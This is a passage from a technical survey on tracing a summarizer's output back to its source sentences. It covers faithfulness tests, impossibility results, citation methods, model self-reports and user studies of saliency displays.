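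On Gemma, ESCI had an entailment gap of 0.228, compared with 0.250 for LIME and 0.289 for Gemma's own account of which sentences it used. ESCI therefore comes fairly close to LIME with much less computation, but the claim that it outperforms a model's self-explanations holds only for Llama in this test.

### Tests that favour a method

Apart from random selection, matching words has the lowest entailment gap in the table, but it also has by far the highest log-likelihood gap. The choice of measure can therefore decide which method ranks first. Rezaee and colleagues warn of circular evaluation, where a method computes its scores from the same quantity that the test measures. In MExGen's results, scores did better when the test used the same scalarizer that had produced them.

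The remedy is to test with a measure that none of the methods uses, so Rezaee and colleagues used only entailment to compare ESCI with methods that need a model's probabilities or internals. On Llama, leave-one-out had a gap of 0.123 and a probability-based version of LIME had 0.149, so both stayed ahead of ESCI. Their lead is more convincing because neither was built to explain entailment.

But even with a different measure, some methods keep an advantage because they resemble the evaluation. ESCI's training formula contrasts the selected sentences with the rest, as the gap does. LIME and leave-one-out work by removing text, which is also how the test works.

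### Texts with holes in them

Shortening a text may also change a model's output because the shortened text is strange. *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (2023) gives the example of a camel photograph in which painting the sky a single colour could change a classifier's prediction, even if the sky had played no part in the original prediction. Similarly, without sentence 1, the bridge item begins with "the bridge's supports" and goes on to "the closure" without having introduced the bridge or its closure. Removing whole sentences at least leaves the text grammatical. Blanking out words makes it stranger, and so can a sufficiency test, which may leave the model with one sentence out of thirty.

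Altered inputs that are unlike a model's training data can distort comparisons between methods. *AttributionLab* (2023) used image models for which the researchers knew the relevant features. When the altered images were unlike the models' training data, the results of deletion and insertion tests differed considerably from the known answer.

One remedy is to retrain the model on shortened texts so that they become familiar. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) objects that this no longer tests the model people are using. If the retrained model does just as well without the highlighted text, the tester also can't tell whether the highlights were wrong or the data contained other clues.

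Another remedy is to replace text with natural wording. In the bridge item, a tester could change "summer" to "autumn" in sentence 3 and see whether the summary changes to "until autumn". *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) uses a language model to write such replacements. In experiments on classifying reviews and news, the ranking of attribution methods stayed consistent when the text was replaced this way, but differed significantly with other kinds of replacement. This is a reason to distrust comparisons based on one way of removing text.

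Replacement works best for names, dates and numbers. Replacing a whole sentence adds new information, which may itself change the summary.

### When methods disagree about the same word

Different methods often highlight different text for the same output. In the biography experiment, the sentence that leave-one-out ranked highest was in the top two scoring levels under attention rollout, which combines attention across layers, in only 13% of cases. With about 15 sentences in a prompt, a sentence picked at random would be there about as often.

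Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, examined such disagreements for gradient × input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. They used models that predict the next word and ran three checks:

- If the model expects a feminine pronoun, the noun with the highest score should be feminine. This tests plausibility.
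- Replacing "nun" with "woman" and "son" with "boy" should leave the map nearly unchanged.
- A smaller model trained to imitate the first should have nearly the same map.

The table shows results for artificial sentences such as "The nun bought the son a gift because", in cases where the model expected a feminine pronoun. The LSTM is a type of recurrent network.

| Model and method | Passed the noun check | Correlation after swapping nouns | Correlation with smaller model |
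|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, SmoothGrad | 100% | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Transformer, integrated gradients | 86.5% | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| LSTM, SmoothGrad | 98.1% | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| LSTM, integrated gradients | 85.3% | 0.74 | 0.44 |

SmoothGrad was the better choice for the transformer. On the LSTM, it nearly always picked the right noun, but its maps were almost unrelated to those it produced for the smaller copy. Ding and Koehn therefore recommend checking a method on the exact model of interest, since even the number of layers can change the result.

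These checks can expose an unstable method, but passing them doesn't prove that a method is faithful. A program that always coloured the third word of the sentence would pass both consistency checks without using the model at all. Agreement between methods isn't proof either. In one sentence whose subject was "fact", all three methods gave "recovery" the highest score, although the model correctly predicted a singular verb. All three methods could be wrong, or the model could have got the right answer from the wrong noun.

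Retraining can cause disagreement as well. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can reflect each trained model, stay the same after retraining and put every pair in order. Two equally good models may rely on different members of a correlated pair, so a ranking that stays the same must either be wrong about one model or leave the pair tied.

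Their remedy is to average scores over at least 25 trained models and report ties. Most of their experiments used tabular data, and an average over 25 summarizers wouldn't explain the one that wrote the summary. Reporting ties is still useful for displays, for instance when two source sentences state the same fact.

### Failures hidden by an average

A good average result can hide misleading highlights in individual articles. Suppose deleting the highlighted sentences lowers the probability of the summary by 0.5 in eight articles and has no effect in two. The average drop is 0.4, even though the highlights in the last two articles are misleading. In the test by Tuckey and colleagues, the map for the plane crash article passed and the map for the executions article failed.

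Published figures often don't show how common such failures are. Rezaee and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.004 for ESCI's gap on Llama, but this measures variation between three random runs of the whole test. It would be just as small if ESCI worked perfectly on half of the biographies and failed on the rest. Pass rates are more informative. On newspaper sentences, SmoothGrad passed Ding and Koehn's check for singular and plural nouns in 84% of cases on the transformer.

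A program could also test its highlights before displaying them. If it highlights three sentences, it can delete them, separately delete each of 100 random sets of three, and check whether deleting the highlighted set does more damage than deleting at least 95 of the random sets. This takes 101 model runs, about three times as many as ContextCite needs to compute its scores. Correct highlights also fail this test if the article repeats the same fact elsewhere. Running the model on the highlighted sentences alone would help identify those cases.

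### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some widely used scores cannot reliably answer certain questions, even when the scores are exact. The theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear, including integrated gradients and Shapley values. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline (or from the average output of several baselines). It is linear if, whenever a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function.

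The theorem is about what happens when one feature changes by up to a small amount δ. The output might rise, fall or stay the same. Bilodeau and colleagues make two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and at least part of the baseline lies outside the range being asked about.
- The models under consideration can behave in any of the ways being compared inside that range and follow straight lines outside it. Neural networks of moderate size can do this.

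A function with one input shows the idea of the proof. With a single baseline x′, completeness alone determines the score:

score = f(x) − f(x′)

Take x = 1 and x′ = 0, and consider three functions:

| Function | Score at x = 1 | If x increases slightly |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 − 0 = 1 | Output rises |
| 3x up to x = 0.5, then 2 − x | 1 − 0 = 1 | Output falls |
| 2x up to x = 0.5, then 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 | Output stays the same |

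All three have the same score because the score depends only on the values at 0 and 1. A function can have any score, however it behaves near 1, if its slope further away is chosen to suit. For inputs with many features, the proof builds such a function for one feature, and linearity ensures that the feature keeps the same score.

Now suppose someone uses a rule to decide from the scores whether the output will rise or fall. Let specificity be the chance of a correct verdict that the rule guarantees for every rising model, and sensitivity the chance it guarantees for every falling model. The theorem states that

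specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Flipping a coin guarantees 0.5 for both, and no rule based on these scores can guarantee more than 0.5 for both.

This is a worst-case result, so the scores could still work well on the models people train. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this with neural networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets. For questions about small changes, integrated gradients and Shapley values were close to guessing in almost all cases. Simple gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on the images.

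For summarizers, the theorem is most relevant to integrated gradients, because word embeddings vary continuously. It doesn't directly cover sentences that are either present or absent, but a similar argument applies. Interchangeable sentences and sentences that help only when together both had Shapley values of 0.4, yet deleting one sentence lowers the probability by 0 in the first case and by 0.8 in the second. No rule based only on these values can distinguish the two cases.

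The theorem leaves several options open. Gradients reliably answer questions about sufficiently small changes, and if the model itself is linear, most methods describe it correctly. It is also possible to query the model directly. Bilodeau and colleagues show that n random queries detect an effect of size ε with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − 2ε / (L × δ))ⁿ

where L limits how fast the output can change. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries are enough for a 92% chance. For ten features together, they estimate about 20,000 queries.

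With summaries, the question is often easier, such as whether the model would still write "until summer" without sentence 3. We can answer it in one run by deleting that sentence and re-scoring the phrase. The theorem is compatible with the good results of integrated gradients on BART because those results came from hiding and showing words, a much larger change than the theorem considers.

### Tests with a known answer

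Testers can avoid some of these problems by setting up cases where they already know which text the model must use. Vakilian and colleagues inserted a sentence giving a random six-digit "magic number" into ordinary long texts, then asked for the number at the end. They kept only the cases where the model answered correctly. The model couldn't have learned a random number in training, so in those cases it must have used the planted sentence. Their measure of dependence on distant text was consistently higher when the sentence was far away than when it was among the last 32 tokens, as it should be.

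Pramanik and colleagues built a less reliable test from 2,000 combined story and science passages. One example asks where in a plant photosynthesis mainly takes place. The science passage contains the answer, but a language model could probably answer correctly without it, so the output may not depend on the passage.

The scoring also penalises methods that spread their scores widely. It adds up the scores of the few words labelled as evidence and subtracts those of the whole story. Suppose a text has 100 words, with 60 in the story and five labelled as evidence. A method that gave every word the same score of 0.01 would get 0.05 − 0.60 = −0.55. With the model GPT-J, ContextCite scored −0.12 and integrated gradients −0.34, but these negative values don't show that either method gave story words higher scores than evidence words.

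Shared wording can make a test too easy. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for tracing outputs to training data, reports that simple word matching did well on earlier benchmarks because the correct evidence repeated the wording of the output. A search for the six digits would also easily find the planted sentence. Rezaee and colleagues made a harder test with 500 output sentences, each with a true source and a distractor on the same topic. ESCI's energy network ranked the true source above the distractor in 95.4% of cases. However, Gemini wrote these examples, so they test whether the network can recognise supporting text, not whether it can find the text that influenced a model.

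Some systems' designs provide a known answer to test highlights against. *ERASER* considers a model faithful by construction if it selects text and then uses only that selection as input. RTSum's list of chosen triples is reliable for the same reason. *GenerationPrograms* (2025) tracks the operations a system performs on source sentences, so it records which sentences went into each piece of text. A tester could check whether an attribution method recovers those sentences. The record shows that a sentence was available but not how much it mattered, so it can't be used to check how the highlights are ranked.

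None of these recent tests with a known answer compares attribution methods on ordinary summaries. Walker and Ewetz used mathematics problems and lists of facts, and the magic-number test used long documents but required only one number as the answer. In the closest precedent, the ContextCite team planted a string, but it turned out not to be why the model refused to summarize an article. A tester therefore has to confirm that the planted text had an effect before counting a method's answer as wrong.

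For summaries, a planted fact should be one that the model has to reword. Suppose the bridge item dates from 2026 and the summary mentions "a 95-year-old bridge". The tester changes the opening year in sentence 4 from 1931 to 1951 and keeps the example only if the age in the new summary changes to 75. The original item can also include a sentence about a "95-page report" as a distractor. A method based on matching words would probably highlight the report, while one that measures influence should highlight the opening year. Statements that draw on many parts of an article are harder to test this way, because changing one fact may not change them.

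## Matching, citing and asking the model as ways to trace a summary

Many tools link a summary to its source without measuring how the source influenced it. Some search the source for similar text, some print citations that the model wrote, and some prompt the model to name the passages it used. These methods take far less computation than removing sentences and rerunning the summarizer, and most of them work with closed chat models. But the links can be useful to a reader even if the linked passages had no effect on the model's wording.

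### Matching by wording and by meaning

*SUMMVIS* (Vig, Kryściński and colleagues, 2021) describes a viewer that sets a summary beside its source and uses coloured underlines to connect word sequences that occur in both. To catch rewording, the viewer also compares the embeddings of single words and puts a dotted underline beneath summary words that have a close enough match in the source. Hovering over such a word shows its closest matches. Summary words that the source doesn't contain appear in bold, and new names appear in red.

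The red marks can be very useful for spotting names that are missing from the source. For one CNN/DailyMail article, three of four summarizers named people the article never mentions. Two of the three were trained on XSum and began with a phrase about a series of letters from journalists, the same habit that Xu and Durrett found in BART. To explain where the names came from, Vig and colleagues had to look beyond the viewer to the training data and the human-written reference, which also contained a name missing from the article.

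They sort summary text into four types. Text that resembles the source in both wording and meaning is extraction, and text that resembles it only in meaning is abstraction. Resemblance in wording alone suggests misinterpretation, and no resemblance at all suggests hallucination. This scheme would miss the error in the bridge summary, which attaches "until summer" to the wrong claim, because the phrase occurs word for word in sentence 3 and means the same thing there.

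A wrong word can also score higher on embedding similarity than a correct one. Vig and colleagues compared two summaries with a reference that named a Timothy Winslow. The invented name "David" had a similarity of 0.28 to "Timothy". The correct word "man" scored 0.21 in one place and 0.02 in another.

*SUMMARY EXPLORER* (Syed, Yousef and colleagues, 2021) is a similar viewer built around the output of 55 summarizers. For each summary sentence, it finds the two source sentences closest in meaning, measured by BERTScore, and the two closest in wording. The first wording match is the source sentence with the highest average of three ROUGE scores. To find the second, the program removes the content words that the first match accounts for from the summary sentence and searches again with the rest.

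A simplified version that only counts shared content words shows why the second search helps. The bridge summary shares "Harwick" and "bridge" with sentence 1 and one word with each of the other sentences, so sentence 1 is the first match. Of the summary's remaining words, only "summer" occurs in the source, so the second search finds sentence 3. The reader then sees both the real date and the probable origin of the wrong one.

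The viewer also extracts relation triples from both texts and aligns them, which can expose errors even when every word comes from the source. One summary said that a woman "was arrested on $10,500 bail", when the article said she had been released on that bail. "Arrested" occurs elsewhere in the article, so a check for new words misses the error. Syed and colleagues found it because the triple for "she was arrested" had no counterpart in the source.

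### A best match that the model did not use

Suppose the bridge item has a fifth sentence: "Harwick's summer fair will take place beside the bridge as planned." The table compares three ways to trace the summary. The similarities are invented, and the last column repeats the earlier figures for sentences 1 to 4.

| Source sentence | Content words shared with the summary | Similarity of sentence embeddings | Drop in probability of "summer" when removed |
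|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the vote) | 2 | **0.80** | −0.24 |
| 2 (the cracks) | 1 | 0.65 | 0.02 |
| 3 (the shop owners) | 1 | 0.70 | **0.54** |
| 4 (the traffic) | 1 | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| 5 (the fair) | **3** | 0.55 | 0.00 |

Matching by words picks the sentence about the fair, which doesn't support the summary and didn't influence the date. The second search also fails, because "cracked", "stay" and "shut" do not appear in the source. Matching by meaning misses sentence 3, which only deletion finds. It picks sentence 1 instead, because a sentence about closing a bridge until spring closely resembles one about a bridge that stays shut until summer.

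Even so, sentence 1 is the best link for someone checking the date, because it shows that the summary is wrong. The link would be just as good if a person had written the summary.

### Matching for analysts

*Where did you get that?* (B, Conroy and colleagues, 2025) tested matching for analysts, who can't report anything without knowing its source. Its experiments, run in 2023, compared two ways to find matching sentences, one based on an entailment model and one on sentence embeddings. Three annotators judged 30 summary sentences for each method, first with one matched sentence shown in context and then with three.

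For this comparison, the team used human-written summaries of sets of ten news articles. Embeddings found better support than the entailment model in both set-ups, and three matched sentences gave better support than one. But embeddings also returned more sentences that annotators judged to contradict the summary, with contradictions marked in 10% of judgements in both set-ups, compared with 0% and 7% for the entailment model.

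The team then used embeddings to trace two kinds of machine summary. GPT-3.5 wrote one kind directly from the documents. For the other, hybrid kind, a program extracted important sentences and GPT-3.5 rewrote them. The hybrid summaries were easier to trace on all three datasets. Annotators found full support for at least 74% of the hybrid sentences about general news and cyber threats, and for 58.9% of those about disasters, where the source documents were a messy mix of tweets, Reddit posts and news.

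Part of this advantage comes from a smaller search. The program looked for matches to hybrid sentences only in the extract, which had about five sentences for the general news, and showed annotators three of them, so even a random choice would often have included the right one. The restriction is still legitimate because the rewriting model received nothing else from the documents, just as RTSum's rewriting model receives only the selected triples.

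Contradictions were also less common with the hybrid method on general news, at 5.6% of judgements against 13.3%. Each figure is based on 90 judgements, so the difference is seven judgements. Annotators also differed widely. Among the three general analysts who read the cyber summaries, one marked 16 contradictions, another three and the third none.

A summary sentence that seemed to contradict a matched source sentence often wasn't wrong. One summary sentence, like its best match, said that showing the soles of one's shoes is the worst insult in Arab countries, while lower-ranked matches said the worst insult was throwing a shoe or hitting someone with one. In other cases the matched sentence described an earlier or later stage of the same events. A reader who finds a contradiction must therefore check that both sentences are about the same thing.

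In *Think Before You Attribute*, Batista, Vatai and Wahib (2025) point out another weakness of picking the closest sentence. Because some sentence is always closest, the method can't leave a sentence unlinked, and it also can't link one to several passages. They trained a classifier to predict whether a sentence needs no reference, one, or several, using 24 features such as the sentence's length and the number of names it contains.

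On two question-answering datasets, the classifier was right 63.9% and 70.6% of the time. Always answering "one" would have scored about the same, since 63% and 71% of the sentences had one reference. After Batista and colleagues corrected the labels in the smaller dataset by hand, accuracy on it rose to 95.7%, compared with 84% for always answering "one". The classifier doesn't use the source text, so it can identify "until summer" as a claim that needs a reference but can't detect that the reference doesn't exist.

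### Citations that the model writes

A language model can also supply the links. The program numbers the source sentences or documents and asks the model to put the matching number after each statement. Droste, Harries and colleagues (*sui-1*, 2026) trained a 24-billion-parameter model to do this for summaries, using more than 22,000 synthetic examples. The model cites individual source sentences and can read up to 100,000 tokens at once. It did better than every open-weight model they compared it with, including models three times its size.

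Other systems write the text first and then search for documents to cite. Wallat and colleagues call such citations unfaithful by design, because the search ignores how the model produced the text. The search may still find the passage the model used, but the procedure doesn't ensure this. Citations written along with the text could at least reflect what the model relied on.

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if the cited document was in the model's input, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. This is narrower than the usual meaning of a faithful explanation. By their definition, citing sentence 3 for "until summer" would be unfaithful because the sentence doesn't support the claim, even though a developer would most want to see that citation.

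Wallat and colleagues tested for citations added after the fact by planting words in documents. They asked real user questions of Command R+, a model trained to answer from documents. From each answer they took a cited statement, typically two to four words such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different document and asked again. A stray phrase is no reason to cite a document, yet the model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when it was chosen at random, and in 57% when the model had earlier judged it relevant without citing it. Both percentages cover only new answers that repeated the statement. The 57% therefore measures how often citations followed the planted words, not how many of the original citations were false.

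Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a control in which they planted nothing. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, gave it five passages per question, and planted four words at a time. In one case the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon's plot summary, although the article on Ledger was still among the passages.

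The control matters most for passages that the answer already cites for another statement. Without any planting, 100% of these passages appear among the citations, because the researchers chose passages that were already cited. The rate of 79% to 90% after planting is therefore not evidence that planting led the model to cite them.

For relevant passages that the model had not cited, the control rate is zero, so the whole effect comes from the planted words. The model followed them for 14.0% and 14.8% of statements on two sets of Wikipedia questions, 9.1% on a third and 2.9% on questions about web pages. These rates are far below 57%, which could be due to the model, the choice of words or the scoring, since Khan and Bhuyan counted every statement. Three search agents trained from the same model, with rewards for correct answers, followed planted words about as often as the original.

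Both experiments show that citations can follow surface wording, but they are weaker evidence about where the answers came from. Qwen may have taken Ledger's name from the article on Ledger both times, in which case the first citation was right and only the second was wrong. To find out, a tester would have to remove or change the cited passage and see whether the answer changes. Wallat and colleagues list this as a separate condition for faithfulness, but their experiment doesn't test it.

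### How a model decides to cite

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the decision to cite inside Llama-3.1-8B. They asked it simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, once with a document that gave the answer and once with an irrelevant one. The prompt told the model to cite the document only if it had used it. The researchers then copied intermediate results from one run into the other and recorded how this changed the model's preference for opening a citation bracket over ending the sentence:

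score = (patched − irrelevant) / (relevant − irrelevant)

Each term is the bracket's logit minus the full stop's. A score of 1 means the copied result fully restored the citation.

The repeated name was an important signal. When the document mentions Uganda, the model marks "Uganda" in the question as a name it has already seen. Swapping the internal result at that one word could restore or break the citation, even though the question was identical in both runs. The internal result at the answer, "Kampala", was not among the most decisive, although Van Dort and Heuss had expected it would be if the model cited a document because it had taken the answer from there.

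They also strengthened the parts of the network involved in citing by 20%, which restored more than 90% of missing citations and hardly affected whether the answers were correct. This suggests that citing and answering are at least partly separate processes. The detailed analysis covers only one model and short factual questions with a single template. If summarizers cite in the same way, they would tend to cite sentences that repeat the names in a statement. In the bridge summary, they would tend to cite sentence 1, regardless of what the model used for the date.

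### Building the summary from recorded operations

Some systems avoid the problem by controlling what the writing model can see. In *GenerationPrograms*, a language model reads the numbered source sentences and writes a short program, with one line for each sentence of the output. Four operations are available: paraphrase, compression, fusion (which merges several sentences) and extract (which copies one). A line for the bridge item might be:

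`fusion(S1, S2, instruction="Say how long the cracked bridge will stay closed.")`

A second call to the language model carries out this line. Given sentences 1 and 2 and the instruction, the model might return "A cracked bridge in Harwick will stay shut until spring". The system automatically cites both sentences. If a line contains other operations, the record shows each intermediate sentence.

The paper compares this method with asking the same model, GPT-4o, to write text and citations together. On summaries of several news articles, the method scored 90.0 out of 100 for citation quality, compared with 55.2 for GPT-4o alone, when both cited single sentences. GPT-4o alone left 32.4% of its sentences uncited, while the programs are designed to leave none. Overlap with human-written summaries was nearly the same (ROUGE-L of 20.0 and 19.3). An automatic judge scores the citations by whether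 the cited text supports the statement. The score therefore measures support, and the argument that the cited text influenced the summary depends on the method's design.

That design guarantees that the model's input contained no other source sentence when it wrote a given line of the summary. Any error in that line came from the input sentences, the instruction or the rewriting. An automatic check found that the input supported 96.3% of fusions and 93.1% of paraphrases on one set of questions, and 90.4% and 82.8% on another. When an operation fails the check, the system can redo that operation alone.

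The instruction can carry information from source sentences that the summary doesn't cite. The planning model has read the whole source when it writes the instruction, so it could write "Say that the cracked bridge will stay shut until summer". The finished sentence would cite sentences 1 and 2, even though the date came from sentence 3 through the instruction. Readers can discover this only if the display shows the instructions as well as the citations.

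The record shows that the planner chose sentences 1 and 2, but not why it passed over the others or whether any of them affected its choice. RTSum's selection stage follows published formulas, but here a language model chooses the sentences. To explain the choice, someone would have to delete source sentences, rerun the planner and see whether the program changes.

*GenerationPrograms* can also start from a finished text and write a program that would rebuild it. On 45 questions with long documents, the sentences named in these programs matched those people had marked as relevant with an average score of 47.4 out of 100, compared with 7.8 for asking a model for citations. The paper calls this contributive attribution, which means identifying what caused the text. However, the test used reference answers that such programs hadn't produced, and the rebuilt versions only partly matched them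 (ROUGE-L of 50.7). A program written afterwards shows one way to get from the source to the text, which may not be how the text was actually produced.

*Attributable by Construction* describes a newer system that works with single claims instead of sentences. It splits each document into claims, ties each claim to an exact quotation and groups claims with the same meaning. It then rewrites selected claims into a summary, ending each sentence with the identifiers of its claims. In news summaries, for statements with several sources, the share of relevant sources it credited rose from 38% to 64%. The system also flags claims on which the documents disagree. In the bridge item, this might place the council's date next to the shop owners' fear, provided the claim keeps the word "fear".

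### Asking the model what it used

Asking the model which sources influenced its output takes the least compute. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, checked such answers against a removal test. Naphade gave Llama-3.1-70B controversial yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, with about nine documents for each. On 200 questions, Naphade asked the model which document would have the most impact if removed. The correct answer was the document whose removal changed the probability of "yes" the most, in either direction, when each document was left out in turn (leave-one-out).

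Llama named the right document for 26% of the questions, compared with about 11% for random guessing. Its answers therefore contain some information, but a display based on them would usually highlight the wrong document.

The low score may partly reflect near ties between documents. The average probability of "yes" was 0.681 without any documents and 0.688 with all of them, though rises and falls may have cancelled out, and the documents did reverse some answers. On many questions, removing any one document may have hardly changed the probability, in which case the "right" document was only slightly ahead of the others. The documents probably also repeated one another's arguments, and leave-one-out can't detect the influence of repeated evidence. A fairer test would count only the questions on which one document clearly mattered most.

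Models can learn to report such effects more accurately. Li, Guo and colleagues (*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, 2026) added a hint such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and recorded whether Qwen3-8B changed its answer when they removed the hint. They then trained a copy of Qwen to predict whether the answer would change and, if so, what the new answer would be.

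| Model making the prediction | Completely correct |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same task | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% |

The untrained model predicted a change only 8.6% of the time, although the hint caused one in about half of the cases. The trained copy of Qwen did much better than the trained Llama model. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that a model has some access to its own workings that another model lacks. They still recommend checking self-reports against direct experiments when the stakes are high.

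Neither study tested summarization. Naphade's model gave a one-word answer, and in the experiment by Li and colleagues the part to remove was always a short hint at the end of the question. The closest evidence on summaries comes from the biography test by Rezaee and colleagues, where Gemma's own account of the sentences it had used scored higher than LIME. That result fits poorly with the 26%, possibly because facts in a biography are easy to match to the sentences that state them.

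In principle, the training method could carry over to summaries. A developer could run ContextCite on thousands of summaries and train a copy of the summarizer to predict the scores. The copy could then predict whether "until summer" would stay in the summary without sentence 3, and nobody would have to delete the sentence to find out. This would be hard because the copy would have to handle dozens of sentences and any possible wording, while Li and colleagues had one hint and four options.

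### When support is enough

Someone who wants to know when the bridge will reopen needs only to see what the source supports. Sentence 1 answers that question whichever sentence the model used. A highlight on sentence 3 alone would be faithful to what the model used, but it could make "until summer" look right. An editor checking names and figures before publication has the same need, so a good match or a correct citation is enough for both readers.

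Influence matters when someone wants to repair the summarizer or predict how it will behave on another text. A developer who sees a match with sentence 1 might conclude that the model misinterpreted "spring", when it actually turned the shop owners' fear into a plan. Influence can matter even when a summary is correct. If a newspaper corrects a date in an article, a model that takes the date from the text will give the new one, but a model that learned the old date in training may still give that, and its earlier citations would not have revealed the problem.

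Wallat and colleagues argue that readers also need faithful citations in law and medicine, where documents are hard to understand and support is hard to check. This seems only partly right. If a patient can't tell whether a study supports a statement about a drug, learning that the model relied on the study helps little, because the model may have misread it. An expert who can judge whether the study supports the statement would help the patient more.

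Matching can reduce the number of runs needed to find which sentences influenced a phrase. A program could take the three best matches, delete each one and re-score the phrase. For an average CNN/DailyMail article, that takes three runs after the first instead of 32. In the table for the bridge item, matching by meaning would pick sentences 1, 3 and 2, and deletion would then single out sentence 3. If the phrase stays just as likely when all three are gone, the model didn't depend on them. The program can then remove the whole text, as Xu and Durrett did, to test whether the model depended on the source at all.

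## How readers use and judge the highlights

A program's scores for the source text can be displayed in different ways. In the bridge example, removing one sentence at a time gave the four source sentences scores of −0.24, 0.02, 0.54 and 0.01 for the word "summer". The table shows these scores in two displays. Display A colours the two highest-scoring sentences yellow and prints their ranks, much as RTSum prints ranks beside its units. Display B uses blue for positive scores and orange for negative ones, and divides each score by the largest to set the strength of the colour.

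| Sentence | Score | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the vote) | −0.24 | no colour | orange, 44% |
| 2 (the cracks) | 0.02 | yellow, rank 2 | blue, 4% |
| 3 (the shop owners) | 0.54 | yellow, rank 1 | blue, 100% |
| 4 (the traffic) | 0.01 | no colour | blue, 2% |

A reader of display A would think the cracks were the second most important reason for "summer" and the council's vote had nothing to do with it. A reader of display B would think the vote made "summer" less likely and the cracks hardly mattered. Both displays are accurate, but ranks hide the gap between 0.54 and 0.02, and a display that always shows two sentences ranks one of them second even when only one sentence mattered.

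If a program colours by absolute value, sentence 1, which has a negative score, gets the same colour as sentence 3 at 44% strength, and a reader would probably take it as a reason for the date. A second colour avoids this, but readers have to learn that orange means "made this word less likely", not "contradicts the summary". (Sentence 1 does both.) *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching* (2023), a study of tools for people who match documents, uses SHAP to highlight both words that raise the match score and words that lower it. According to the paper, earlier findings conflict on whether SHAP helps with practical tasks.

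Display B has a weakness too, because the highest score always gets full colour, even for a word like "in" that hardly depends on the source. On a fixed scale, where full colour means a drop of 1.0 in probability, sentence 3 would be coloured at 54% strength for "summer", and no sentence would exceed 1% for "in". But many maps would then look almost blank.

### How people read the colours

Even with a sensible scale, readers don't perceive the colours exactly as intended. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowdworkers 150 coloured sentences from customer reviews. The crowdworkers rated how important one word in each sentence was to the model, from 1 to 7. The scores behind the colours were random, so participants could judge importance only from the colours.

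Colour strength had by far the largest effect on the ratings, as it should. But ratings also rose with word length, up to about eight letters, and fell in longer sentences. Words with a strongly positive or negative meaning got higher ratings, probably because participants mixed in their own view of what mattered in a review. A word's rank within its sentence also affected its rating, which suggests that people compare shades with one another instead of reading them against a fixed scale. Some participants treated very pale colours as no colour, which is a problem for any display that uses pale shades to show weak influence.

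In a later experiment with 60 people, Schuff and colleagues replaced the coloured backgrounds with a bar for each word. The bars removed the effect of word length, since long words no longer had a larger coloured area, but not the effect of rank.

The colour of neighbouring words also affects how important a word looks. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test with 100 people and sentences from Wikipedia in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*. With random scores, a strong colour on the first word of a common phrase such as "New York" tended to make a moderately coloured second word look more important, while strong colours on unrelated neighbours tended to make a word look less important. With real SHAP scores, neighbours still had an effect but in a different pattern, so a designer couldn't easily correct for it. Jacovi and colleagues question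 whether displays should keep colouring single words.

Both studies used isolated sentences. Colouring whole sentences in an article avoids the problem of neighbouring words within a phrase, but a long sentence still has a larger coloured area than a short one with the same score.

### One map for the summary or one for each word

PartitionSHAP produces a separate map for each token of the summary, while MExGen produces one map for the whole summary. Monteiro Paes and colleagues consider separate maps harder to interpret, because the reader has to choose a summary token first and each source passage has many scores.

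However, a single map for the whole summary can obscure which source sentence most affects a particular word. Removing sentence 3 lowers the log-probability of "summer" by 2.3. If it affects no other word, the average over the ten words of the summary falls by 0.23. Suppose that removing sentence 2 lowers the log-probability of "cracked" by 4.0, or 0.40 on average. The map then ranks sentence 2 first, and a reader who doubts the date will check the wrong sentence.

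Showing every combination at once isn't easy on readers either. In *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, Eidt and Feldhus (2026) tested a web tool that includes a grid of scores for every pair of input and output tokens. Eighteen computer science students gave the grid a median of 3 out of 5 for ease of use, the lowest rating in the study. They still did very well on comprehension questions about the tool's three pages, averaging 0.95 to 1.00 depending on their experience. But the tool also explained each chart in words, so the students may have learned more from the text than from the grid. For a summary, showing the map for a single phrase when the reader clicks on it seems a reasonable compromise.

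### Which maps practitioners judged faithful

Monteiro Paes and colleagues asked 88 machine-learning practitioners at a large technology company to compare maps for DistilBart's summaries of ten XSum articles, chosen for variety and to avoid sensitive topics and obvious errors. Each participant compared seven pairs of maps. For each pair, they chose the map that better explained how the model had produced the summary and the map they preferred.

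Readers tended to judge maps based on BERTScore, which compares the wording of the new and original summaries, more faithful than maps based on the model's log-probabilities. With C-LIME as the scoring method, they chose the BERTScore map 54.5% of the time and the log-probability map 35.2% of the time, and otherwise called the two identical. With L-SHAP, the figures were 60.2% and 34.1%. The lead was statistically significant but may be small, because the confidence interval for BERTScore's overall share ran from 50% to 65%. When asked which map they preferred, about 64% chose BERTScore.

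The automated tests had instead favoured log-probability maps, though these didn't come first on every measure.

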